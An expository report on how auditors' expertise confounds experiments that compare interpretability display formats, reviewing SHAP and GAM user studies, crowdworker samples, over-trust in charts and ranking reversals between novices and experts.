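# Auditor expertise as a confound in experiments on interpretability displays

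## Displays, auditors and how expertise can distort a comparison

Interpretability research investigates how machine-learning models produce their outputs. Most of its methods give a person something to look at, such as a bar chart, a curve, a picture or a paragraph of text. Any such presentation of a model's workings is an interpretability display, and its form is the display format. Different formats can show the same information. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), an experiment on loan recommendations, includes two charts of the same numbers. A waterfall plot stacks a separate bar for each input, while a force plot lays all the inputs' contributions end to end in a single bar.

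Researchers test how readable displays are by having people work with different formats, then ranking the formats by how well those people did. Many of the participants are crowdworkers or students, but the auditors who examine the most capable AI models to find out how they work or what is wrong with them are specialists. A ranking that holds for crowdworkers or students may not hold for these auditors.

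### Four displays

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides one prediction among the model's input features. It starts from a base value, the model's average output over its training data, and gives each feature a positive or negative contribution so that the base value plus the contributions equals the prediction. In an invented example, a loan model has an average score of 40. For one applicant, a steady job adds 20, a good income adds 10 and an unpaid debt subtracts 25, giving a score of 45. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, give the real example of a model that estimates from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one individual, the contributions bring the prediction down to −6.75 in log-odds, a probability of roughly 0.1%, and the largest contribution comes from having no capital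 gains. The chart shows what moved this model's output for this person, not whether the person would earn more after buying some shares, and it includes no warning against reading it that way.

A glass-box model needs no division after the fact. *DNAMite* (2024) defines it as a model that a collection of simple plots describes completely, and contrasts it with SHAP applied to an opaque model, which is inexact. The usual kind is the generalized additive model, or GAM:

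f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant and each function f depends on a single feature, so anyone can plot it as a curve. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows such a curve for a measure of blood oxygenation in intensive care. The predicted risk of death is high for patients with a low value and low for those with a value near 1,000. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) shows a curve from a model of death from pneumonia, in which a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk. The curve shows exactly how the model uses asthma, but a reader needs some medical knowledge to find it odd. Caruana and colleagues concluded from the data that asthma patients typically get prompt, aggressive treatment, so the model would badly underestimate the danger to an asthmatic who had not received it.

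Feature visualization is used for networks that classify images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes it as generating examples of what a network, or a part of one, responds to. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the procedure starts from random noise and alters the image step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit, with constraints that keep the image from turning into more noise. A unit that responds to dogs might yield a swirl of snouts and eyes. The simpler alternative is to pick photographs that strongly activate the unit. These are easier to recognise, but a photograph of a dog with a ball doesn't show which of the two the unit responds to.

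Researchers also study language models through graphs of their internal features. Many obtain these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's dense internal activity using a few active features from a very large set. They hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI developer Anthropic, uses a close relative called a transcoder, which replaces part of the model and approximates what that part computes. Each resulting attribution graph applies to a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the graph's nodes as inputs, features and outputs, with weighted arrows showing how much each node contributes to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a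 Large Language Model*.

A common small example is the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. In a readable graph, arrows run from "Dallas" through features for Texas and for capital cities to the answer, Austin. *ADAG* (2026) works through this prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An intervention on the feature group labelled "capital city first token" made Texas the most likely answer, at 93.4%. A similar intervention on "western state capitals" left Austin at 96.5%. The full graph contains many weak groups like the second, with labels about other states, and readers have to learn to discount them.

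Someone also has to make the groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, describe this as a slow manual step and give it to a language model, which recovered a group for the intermediate step (the state) in 97 of 100 such prompts. The results of an experiment on graphs therefore depend partly on how well someone prepared the graphs.

### Readers, and how to mark their answers

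This report distinguishes four groups of readers. A lay user, or novice, has no training in machine learning. A data scientist builds or evaluates machine-learning models at work but does not research interpretability. An interpretability specialist develops or regularly uses methods for inspecting a model's internal workings. A domain expert is skilled in the subject of the model's predictions, as a radiologist is with scans, and may or may not know machine learning.

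The last definition is independent of the others, because a person can know a great deal about lungs and nothing about neural networks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, therefore treat knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI as three separate quantities. Other researchers define expertise differently, so a reader can't infer much from the word "expert" in an abstract. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, count anyone with a background in programming, IT, machine learning or computer science as a "technical expert", which groups web developers with interpretability researchers. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reports a scheme in which "data experts" know the field of application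 but little about AI.

Engineers and decision-makers may also want different things from the same chart. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers giving decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables. The engineers read the list easily and think it provides a transparent rationale, but the decision-makers ask why one variable outranks another, what a feasible intervention would change, and whether the data are sound in all conditions. This account is based on practical experience and a reading of the literature, not an experiment, but it makes it plausible that the best format depends on the reader.

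Researchers need a way to score understanding. Asking people whether they understood is easy but unreliable. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 user studies, notes that perceived and actual understanding often disagree. A common objective task is forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output for a given input, and researchers check the predictions by running the model. But auditors usually want to know why a model produced an output, and a participant may predict outputs well using a mistaken idea of how the model works.

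With an ordinary model, the experimenters may not know the true reason themselves. If they plant a mechanism in the model, such as a fault, a rule or an objective, they can mark an auditor's account of it right or wrong. Lin and Fukuyama did something close to this with simulated data. They gave two of ten features large effects on the outcome and the other eight small random ones, then trained three kinds of model. Charts of average SHAP values ranked the first two features highest every time. The researchers knew the charts were right because they had written the rule, whereas they could not have checked this for the census model. The rule was in the data, so a poor model might have missed it, but theirs classified 89% to 96% of test cases correctly. Studies with people can count the bugs that participants find or measure the share who spot a bias. A known answer also exposes over-trust,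 or relying on a tool or model more than its evidence warrants.

### Two ways for expertise to mislead

Suppose researchers plant a fault in a model and ask novices and experts to find it, giving some a text explanation and others a graph. The numbers below are invented.

| Accuracy (invented) | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70% | 72% |
| Graph | 55% | 84% |
| Graph minus text | −15 points | +12 points |

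Suppose no single study had collected all four results. One laboratory tested text on novices and reported 70%, and another tested the graph on experts and reported 84%. A reviewer comparing the two papers finds the graph 14 points ahead and recommends it to everyone. Novices who follow the advice lose 15 points. For experts, the estimate of 14 is close to the true gain of 12, but only because the two groups happen to score almost the same with text. If the laboratories had instead tested the graph on novices and text on experts, the reviewer would have compared 55% for the graph with 72% for text and steered experts away from their better format.

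Expertise is a confound in this comparison because it affects the scores and differs between the studies along with the format. The difference in scores therefore combines the effects of expertise and format. This can mislead the reviewer even when the format has the same effect on everybody. If experts score 85% with text and 70% with the graph, and novices score 70% with text and 55% with the graph, then text is 15 points better for both groups. But the reviewer, comparing novices who used text with experts who used the graph, sees 70% in both studies and concludes that the formats are equally good. The standard solution is to run one study and assign the formats at random, so that the people who get text are on average as expert as those who get the graph.

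The other problem is that the effect of the format may depend on expertise, which randomization does not fix. Statisticians then call expertise an effect modifier. In the table, a perfectly randomized study of novices correctly finds that the graph lowers their scores by 15 points, but this result can't be used to estimate the graph's effect on experts.

If researchers report only the average, adding a few experts does little to show that experts do better with the graph. With nine novices to each expert, text scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 72 = 70.2%, and the graph scores 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 84 = 57.9%. Text leads by 12.3 points, even though the experts did much better with the graph. If experts make up a share p of the sample, the graph's average advantage is −15 + 27p points, so the graph leads only when experts are more than 15/27 of the participants, or about 56%.

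The 27 in that formula is the interaction, the difference between the format's effects in the two groups: 12 − (−15) = 27 points. To measure it, researchers have to test both formats in both groups and compare the effects, which takes far more people than comparing two formats in one group. An interaction doesn't always change which format is best. If the experts had scored 70% with the graph, the format's effect on them would have been −2 points and the interaction 13, and text would still have been the better choice for both groups. Interactions are a concern when they produce a ranking reversal, in which the best format for one group is not the best for another.

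Researchers also cannot assign expertise at random. Experts and crowdworkers differ in pay, motivation and much else, and any of these differences may produce what looks like an effect of knowledge. Ziadeh and Knoche faced this problem when they tried to explain why studies disagree about automation bias, the habit of accepting an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement. Nine studies in their review found the bias and four did not. All four that did not find it tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that did used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, for tasks in which the workers had no knowledge or stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Expertise is thus a confound across this literature, but the contrast cannot show that knowledge caused the difference. The crowdworkers also had reason to hurry, and Ziadeh and Knoche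 attribute much of the bias to a lack of incentive.

Varying expertise by changing the task also changes the subject matter, which could also affect the results. In an experiment by Wang and Yin that Ma reviews, participants had relevant knowledge when predicting reoffending but not when predicting forest cover, and the value of different explanations changed between the two tasks.

### Who takes part

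Most proposals for explaining AI are never tested with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that 128 (0.7%) included a human study.

When studies do include people, the participants are mostly lay users. Peters and Carman examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Lay users were the only target group in 69.1% of them, technical experts in 10.5% and domain experts in 6.4%. The "lay" label is partly a presumption, because 107 of the 152 studies in that category gave no sign that anyone had asked the participants about their technical background. Of those 107 studies, 84 drew conclusions about users or people in general.

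The split between quantitative and qualitative studies matters more for ranking display formats. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) re-counts the same data and finds that 87% of the quantitative studies targeted lay users, while only 5% targeted experts alone. Among the qualitative studies, which rely on interviews and free responses, about 70% targeted experts alone. Quantitative results therefore come overwhelmingly from novices, while researchers' knowledge of experts comes largely from talking to a few of them.

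Narrower reviews mostly agree. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that, among studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, at least 61.8% tested laypeople and 5.9% tested AI experts, while 16.2% did not say who took part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that only 34 of 121 studies reported what participants knew about AI. Healthcare is the exception, since most studies there recruit people with medical training, but *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) finds that only 9 of 116 groups of participants had knowledge of both medicine and machine learning. Experts take part more often at the design stage. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) finds that a third of the papers that analysed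 users' needs consulted people with machine-learning expertise.

Recent experiments continue the pattern. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) recruited 128 people through the crowdwork site Prolific in August 2026 and excluded anyone with a doctorate to keep specialists out. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares explanations given as rules with explanations given as numerical weights, kept 340 Prolific participants after a comprehension test removed 300 others. *CoAX* (2026) kept 335 and dropped 165. Such screening is sensible, since a person who cannot read a chart at all reveals little about its merits. But the results then describe novices who could follow a short tutorial. In *Rules or Weights?*, that was slightly more than half of those who tried.

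*XALIGN* (2026) is at the other end. It is a visual tool meant partly for practitioners who audit models, and its developers present their think-aloud interviews with three experts as initial feedback. Few studies cross format with expertise, as the invented table does. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) does so with ten novices and ten experts. Half of each group saw three explanations one after another, and the other half saw them together. This left five people in each cell, and the study measured usability and satisfaction but not whether participants understood the model correctly.

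## Data scientists using SHAP and glass-box models

Most experiments on display formats use lay participants, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined whether SHAP and generalized additive models (GAMs) help data scientists catch the faults they meet in ordinary work. The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company and listed six common problems. They then watched eleven others look for those problems, and finally surveyed 197 people. Everyone in the last two stages used one of two free packages, either InterpretML, which trains a GAM and plots its curves, or SHAP, which explains the predictions of a model that people cannot read directly.

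### Looking for six problems

The eleven participants ranged from intern to machine-learning researcher and rated their familiarity with GAMs or SHAP at 4 out of 7 on average. Each received a notebook (a page that combines data, code and charts) containing US census records from 1994, a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and one of the two tools. The researchers randomly assigned six people to the GAM and five to SHAP. Participants explored freely with a printed tutorial, then answered ten questions, six of which were about the problems.

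| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave one kind of employer several names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two features that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
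| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. The researchers marked generously, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. The average also overstates how much the tools helped, because most of it comes from the last two rows. Anyone can doubt a 1994 model without looking at a chart, and the question about 20 misclassified people tests whether participants realise that 20 cases are too few to answer it. In the first four rows, which concern faults in the data, the group noticed 11 problems out of a possible 44, an average of one per person. Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their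 confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The age fault shows that someone can read a chart correctly and still miss the problem. The researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. One GAM user saw the peak, did not know the reason for it and concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a statistical test, found that the result matched the chart and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

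A partial replication had a different result on this one fault. For a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) ran similar sessions with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING, using credit applicants' records. Nine of the ten noticed a spike that Baghele had planted in the same way. They also rated their likelihood of deploying the model at only 2.85 out of 7. Bank staff may be warier of such models, and several said they would check odd results with colleagues on the business side. But these participants spoke their answers instead of typing them, which gave Baghele more remarks to credit, and Baghele alone coded the answers. Two of the people who remarked on the spike did not pursue it, and one of them still gave the top confidence rating.

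On the other three data faults, the bank's data scientists did no better than Kaur's participants. Of the ten, one noticed the duplicate categories, two noticed the redundant features and one noticed the arbitrary bands. A spike is easy to see in a curve, but redundant features show up as two weak features, and the viewer has to suspect that they are the same thing. An auditor's performance with a display therefore depends heavily on which fault the experimenters plant.

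### Normal and scrambled charts

Eleven people are too few for comparing the tools, so Kaur and colleagues built a survey around the same data and models. They recruited through mailing lists at a large technology company and through social media, and admitted only people who rated their machine learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. Removing junk responses left 197 participants. They saw the output of commands that people in the observed sessions had commonly run, but could not run code themselves.

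The researchers randomly assigned each person to GAM or SHAP, and to normal or scrambled charts, which gave four groups of 46 to 51 people. In the scrambled charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. These charts looked as polished as the normal ones but misrepresented the model. If data scientists were checking the explanations against what they know about income, the scrambled charts should have alarmed them.

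Four multiple-choice questions with known answers tested whether participants could read the charts. A typical one asked which feature was third most important according to the explanation. The right answer was whatever the chart showed, even if the chart was nonsense. GAM users scored higher than SHAP users on these questions, felt more confident that they understood the charts and reported a lower mental load. Scrambling did not affect any of the three measures.

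The researchers preregistered 40 comparisons, five for each of eight outcomes. They did not correct for the number of tests, so at the usual 5% threshold about two would have been statistically significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. The GAM advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared on all three measures both for people with normal charts and for those with scrambled ones.

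Scrambling lowered participants' confidence that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more sceptical than SHAP users. But it did not change how ready participants thought the model was for deployment, or how many voiced a suspicion. Across the survey, 18.3% gave the model a low deployment rating, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining two-thirds or so were in favour. The decision was hypothetical, and approving a bad model had no consequences for participants. Some also based their rating on performance figures and hardly considered the explanations. Still, people who doubted the model because of a nonsensical chart were generally willing to release it.

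Kaur and colleagues also asked participants to describe the charts' axes. One axis of each chart shows a score, which in a SHAP chart for one person is the amount by which a feature moves that person's prediction up or down. The table shows how good participants' descriptions were for charts of a single prediction, a single feature and the whole model.

| Description of the score axis | One prediction | One feature | Whole model |
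|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the bottom row often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. The marking was strict, since someone who writes "SHAP value" may know more than that. But even counting the incomplete answers, only 22% could say what the score meant in the easiest chart. The accuracy result therefore shows that the GAM charts were easier to read, but participants did not necessarily understand the GAM better, since a person can find the third-longest bar without knowing what its length stands for.

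### How the charts won trust

Kaur and colleagues trace the over-trust partly to the charts themselves. Participants were excited to see a model displayed, and some took the existence of a clear chart as evidence that the model was sound. One GAM user said that no other tool had shown a model in this way, called it very transparent and trusted it more for that reason. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tests this kind of persuasion directly. It showed 83 crowdworkers explanations of a discriminatory model with one of three levels of "trust junk", material that might persuade them that the model was fair and useful. As the title indicates, the trust junk led to unjustified support for the model. The participants were crowdworkers, but the remarks of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study suggest that technical training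 does not remove the effect.

Another source of trust was the tools' reputation. One SHAP user admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. Popularity is a sensible reason to choose software, since thousands of users tend to find the bugs, but it is little help in judging a chart of one particular model, because SHAP can work perfectly and still report the influence of a corrupted feature. Baghele found nobody at the bank who relied on popularity, so this habit may vary between workplaces.

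Participants also made up stories to fit what they saw. One person with a scrambled SHAP chart combined college education, full-time private employment, marriage and race into a description of a high earner, and judged that it made "actual sense". Another, who had a normal chart, attributed a positive score for widowed people to their inheritances. Such stories are easy to make up with census data, because almost any feature has some believable connection with income. An auditor also has to form such hypotheses, but then has to look for evidence that could refute them, which many participants did not do.

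Explanations supplied to people can have a similar effect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a language model's written explanations of charts raised crowdworkers' trust from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5 and their sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. Neither rating measures whether they understood correctly. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) proposed rethinking interpretability with sensemaking theory, which concerns how people make sense of situations that puzzle them.

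Some participants did not over-trust the tools. Two of the eleven people in the observed sessions under-used them. One did so after realising that they did not know how the SHAP values were calculated, and wanted to recheck every answer. In the survey, some who gave the model low ratings had noticed the oddity at ages 37 and 38 or asked for more thorough tests before any release.

Knowing a chart's weaknesses doesn't necessarily stop people from relying on it. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten experienced users of interpretability tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. They recruited some by writing to people who had blogged about the packages or contributed code to them. All ten used the standard feature ranking that SHAP, InterpretML and similar tools provide, which averages the absolute size of each feature's contribution to predictions over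 the training data.

The average can hide a feature that matters a lot for a few people. Suppose a rare illness adds 5 to the risk score of one patient in 100 and nothing to anyone else's, while another feature adds 0.1 to everybody's. The illness averages 0.05 and ranks below the other feature, although it determines the outcome for the patients who have it. Several of the ten users knew about this problem but still used the ranking to get an overall sense of a model, to check that it relied on reasonable features and to explain it to other people.

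Okeson and colleagues then showed seven people the usual ranking, followed by a set of rankings based on four statistics, including the range between a feature's highest and lowest contribution. As the participants saw more of the model's complications, they became less certain that they understood it. They also worried about how long such comparisons would take. The researchers did not score anyone's answers, so the interviews can't show whether the lower confidence was more justified. But the participants were experienced users, and they seem to have relied on a simple chart mainly because it was quick.

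### Working without the tools

The 2020 survey had no group without an interpretability tool, so it could not show whether the charts helped or harmed. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They suspected that practitioners treat a ready-made explanation as a reason to stop thinking. They based this on bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, which is called satisficing.

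The 119 participants included data scientists, machine-learning engineers and researchers. They worked with census data containing the same age fault and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had a standard model with no built-in explanations. Two groups had fixed charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two groups had interactive tools. One used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with a GAM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with SHAP.

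| Condition | Minutes | Accuracy | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.16 | 3.08 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.29 | 1.42 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.49 | 1.48 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.47 | 3.18 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.72 | 3.52 |

People without a tool took four to six times as long as those with one and were 15 to 18 points more accurate. The researchers had hoped interactive features would make people think harder. Participants found the interactive tools more laborious, but answered no better and no more slowly than people with fixed charts. One participant complained of too many colours, words and toggles.

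All four groups that used tools scored close to chance. Each question had five options, of which two were correct, two were wrong but tempting and one was plainly wrong, so someone choosing at random would have been right 40% of the time. One question, for example, showed a person's chart with the prediction hidden. A tempting wrong answer was that the person earned less because the starting value was strongly negative, when the positive contributions outweighed everything negative.

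The SHAP group's results raise a doubt about the satisficing theory. A person who settles for a good-enough answer should avoid the plainly wrong option, but the SHAP group chose it 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The GAM group chose it only 10% of the time, which fits satisficing better. Some SHAP users may have been hurrying through the questions more than satisficing with the chart.

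People without a tool had to find or write code for any explanation they wanted, and they used twice as many hints as people with fixed charts. At least one hint contained the same chart that the tool groups saw from the start. The advantage of the group without a tool may therefore come from having to work with the data before seeing a chart. Everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of performance, which rewarded finishing quickly, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that paying for good performance might change the results. An auditor with days for the task and a reputation at stake would probably not stop after four minutes. A finished chart could still replace that auditor's own checks, but this experiment provides little evidence of how large that danger would be.

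### What the GAM advantage consists of

GAMs beat SHAP in the 2020 survey, but the comparison mixes the effects of the model, the method of explanation and the design of the charts. GAM users saw charts of a GAM, while SHAP users saw charts of LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees. Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to use both tools on one model, but computing SHAP explanations for the GAM was not feasible.

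The difference between the models is probably the least of these problems. They were almost equally accurate on new cases, at 90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for LightGBM. *InstaSHAP* (2025) derives a rule from the mathematical relation between GAMs and SHAP. If a GAM can easily match an opaque model's accuracy on some data, SHAP explanations of the opaque model can generally be trusted there. By that rule, the SHAP charts in the survey should have been fairly faithful, so it is more likely that SHAP users struggled with the presentation.

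Remarks from the observed sessions support this. One SHAP user asked whether measuring each contribution in the force plot, which lays them all end to end, required calipers. InterpretML shows a prediction as a sorted list of bars. SHAP values can also be shown as sorted bars, so a different SHAP chart might have narrowed the gap. If so, the survey is stronger evidence for bars over force plots than for GAMs over SHAP.

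Microsoft Research developed the algorithm behind InterpretML's GAMs, as its page for *Interpreting Interpretability* notes, and five of the study's six researchers worked there. They registered their comparisons before analysing the data, which limits how much a preference for their own tool could affect the results. An independent replication would still be useful.

The 2024 experiment compared the same two tools as the survey, though Kaur led both studies. The GAM group was only 1.8 points more accurate than the SHAP group, and the difference was not significant. This does not contradict the survey. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 points in favour of SHAP to 12 points in favour of the GAM. Both groups also scored near the guessing rate, which left little room for one format to do worse than the other. The experiment's questions were harder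 because participants had to explain errors and work out what would change a prediction, while survey participants had to read a fact off a chart. The GAM may make charts easier to read without improving the reasoning that auditors need to do.

### What experience changes

Neither experiment included lay users, so we can't use them to compare data scientists with the crowdworkers in most studies. But experience varied within both samples. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, and who used it more in their daily work, tended to read the charts more accurately. People with longer experience, and those who read the charts better, also tended to give lower deployment ratings, which fits the optimistic view that expertise makes people better auditors.

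However, experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and confidence in the model (−0.27). Squaring these correlations shows that experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation, respectively, although Kaur and colleagues call the first correlation strong. For 197 people, a correlation of −0.17 also has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, not below 0.01 as reported. The researchers did not preregister these analyses and present them as exploratory. But they also excluded people with little or no experience, and a narrow range of experience tends to shrink a correlation, so the difference between lay users and data scientists could be larger.

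Individual cases vary widely. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, because they would soon age out of that group. Another with four years of experience looked at scrambled GAM charts and saw no problems. Experience itself led some participants to over-trust. One said they had seen similar performance figures before and would deploy the model because of them.

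*Interpretability Gone Bad* gives even less reason to expect experience to have much effect. Experience with machine learning or with the tools did not predict whether participants satisficed. Participants with more hours of using interpretability tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart made most tempting, but the statistical model behind this result explained only about 9% of the variation.

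The two studies also found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In 2020, participants who felt that they understood the charts were more often right (correlation 0.49). In 2024, participants who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (correlation −0.25). Reading a bar and reasoning about a model are different tasks, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The 2024 correlation also pools all five groups, and participants without a tool were more accurate and less confident than the rest. This difference could produce a negative correlation even if more confident participants did no worse within each group.

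None of these analyses shows whether the better format depends on experience. For that, the researchers would need a model such as:

accuracy = a + b × GAM + c × experience + d × (GAM × experience)

Here GAM is 1 for people who used the GAM and 0 for people who used SHAP. The coefficient c is the benefit of experience for SHAP users, and d is the change in the GAM's advantage with each extra unit of experience. If d were clearly negative, the GAM would help beginners more than veterans, and SHAP might be better for a sufficiently experienced person. Kaur and colleagues estimated the effect of experience on reading accuracy, but the variables they list for that analysis include neither the tool nor its interaction with experience. Their survey data would permit the test, though with self-rated experience and about 100 people per tool, it would probably detect only a large interaction.

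Adjusting for expertise does not answer the question either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts review cases with different versions of SHAP-style explanations and without explanations. Its statistical model includes the analysts' experience and their familiarity with machine learning and Shapley values. These terms correspond to c in the equation above, not to d.

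*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, 2026) is the closest recent follow-up. It compares data scientists directly by skill, though with SHAP alone. The researchers observed 12 experts and 11 novices as they explored a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices were mostly students, engineers and software developers with some knowledge of machine learning, so they were not lay users. The novices answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly, and the experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question, and with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'.

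Novices studied every chart, spent more of their time on the tutorial and treated SHAP as the truth about the data. Experts started with a hypothesis, skimmed the charts and often wrote their own code to check a point. Skimming lost them marks because many of the questions were about the charts. Several experts also blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two of the twelve correctly distinguished these from problems with SHAP and saw that SHAP could help find them. An expert auditor who wrongly blamed SHAP in this way would dismiss the display and miss the evidence of a fault in it.

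Experts and novices also preferred opposite formats. Novices liked simple bar charts and found the denser displays cluttered. Experts found the bars too simple and favoured plots of a feature's effect across many passengers and tables showing which changes would flip a prediction. Naqvi and colleagues report preferences and one overall score for each group, but not accuracy with each kind of chart. Because people do not always do best with the chart they like, these results can't establish a ranking reversal, in which experts perform better with dense charts and novices with simple ones. Some experts who preferred the dense plots complained that they could not tell how SHAP had calculated the values in them.

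The study also did not clearly separate experts from novices. The researchers planned to class people who scored 67% or more on a test of AI knowledge as experts, with rare adjustments after an interview. But in the published list of participants, seven of the eleven novices scored above that threshold, and one of them equalled the best expert's score of 93.55%. One expert scored 45%. The interviews may have been a better guide to skill than the test, but they made expert status depend on the interviewers' judgement for about a third of the sample.

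## Three SHAP charts tested on crowdworkers

In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, the model varied along with the charts. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* by showing the same SHAP values in three kinds of chart. Their participants, all crowdworkers, did about equally well with a bar chart and a waterfall plot, and somewhat worse with a force plot. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts and write that their advice applies to users with any level of AI experience. Their evidence about lay users is fairly good, but they have very little about experts.

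### One prediction in three charts

In an invented example, the model's average prediction is $22,000 (the real study used house prices from the 1970s). For one house, the number of rooms adds $6,000, the local crime rate subtracts $3,000 and the tax rate subtracts $2,000, so the model predicts $23,000.

In a bar chart, every bar starts from the same zero line. The bar for rooms extends 6 units to the right, and the bars for crime and tax extend 3 and 2 units to the left. The order of importance is easy to see, but a reader who wants the combined effect has to add up the values.

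A waterfall plot shows how the features' contributions add up to the prediction. SHAP's standard version starts at the bottom with the average, 22. The tax bar runs from 22 down to 20, the crime bar from 20 down to 17, and the rooms bar from 17 up to the prediction, 23. Each bar starts where the last one ended, so the bars no longer share a baseline and their lengths are harder to compare.

A force plot puts all the features' contributions on one line, where those raising the price meet those lowering it at the prediction, here 23. Rooms spans 17 to 23 and pushes the price up from the left. Crime spans 23 to 26 and tax spans 26 to 28, and both push it down from the right. The upward push is 6 and the downward push is 5, so the prediction is 1 above the average. A newcomer could easily be puzzled that the features lowering the price sit at the high end of the scale.

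### Results of the two experiments

Collaris and colleagues trained a LightGBM model on twelve features of houses in Boston and picked two houses at random. They recruited participants through Prolific, required at least a bachelor's degree, and paid £3 for about 25 minutes. Each person answered nine questions about one house using one chart, then nine about the other house using a different chart. The researchers assigned the pair of charts at random and balanced the order of charts and houses.

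Two of the nine questions were about importance, four were about the direction of a feature's effect, and three were about additivity, meaning that contributions sum to a combined effect. For the invented house, the correct answers would be that rooms matter most, that tax lowers the price, and that rooms and crime together add $3,000.

After attention checks, 267 people remained in the first experiment. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients of the published statistical model for a participant of average ability, averaged over the two orders.

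| Chart | Importance | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Participants scored about six percentage points lower overall with the force plot, or a little over half a question out of nine. The entire drop was on the importance and additivity questions. They also took longer to answer the importance questions with the force plot and rated it less informative. The waterfall plot is designed to show additivity, but its apparent lead over the bar chart on those questions was too uncertain to count as a difference.

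Collaris and colleagues report that people did worse with the force plot mainly when they saw it first, and suggest that seeing a bar chart or waterfall plot beforehand helped them understand it. Their coefficients support this for additivity, but on the importance questions the force plot's deficit did not shrink when people saw it later. When the waterfall plot came second, people did slightly better with it than with the bar chart on direction and additivity.

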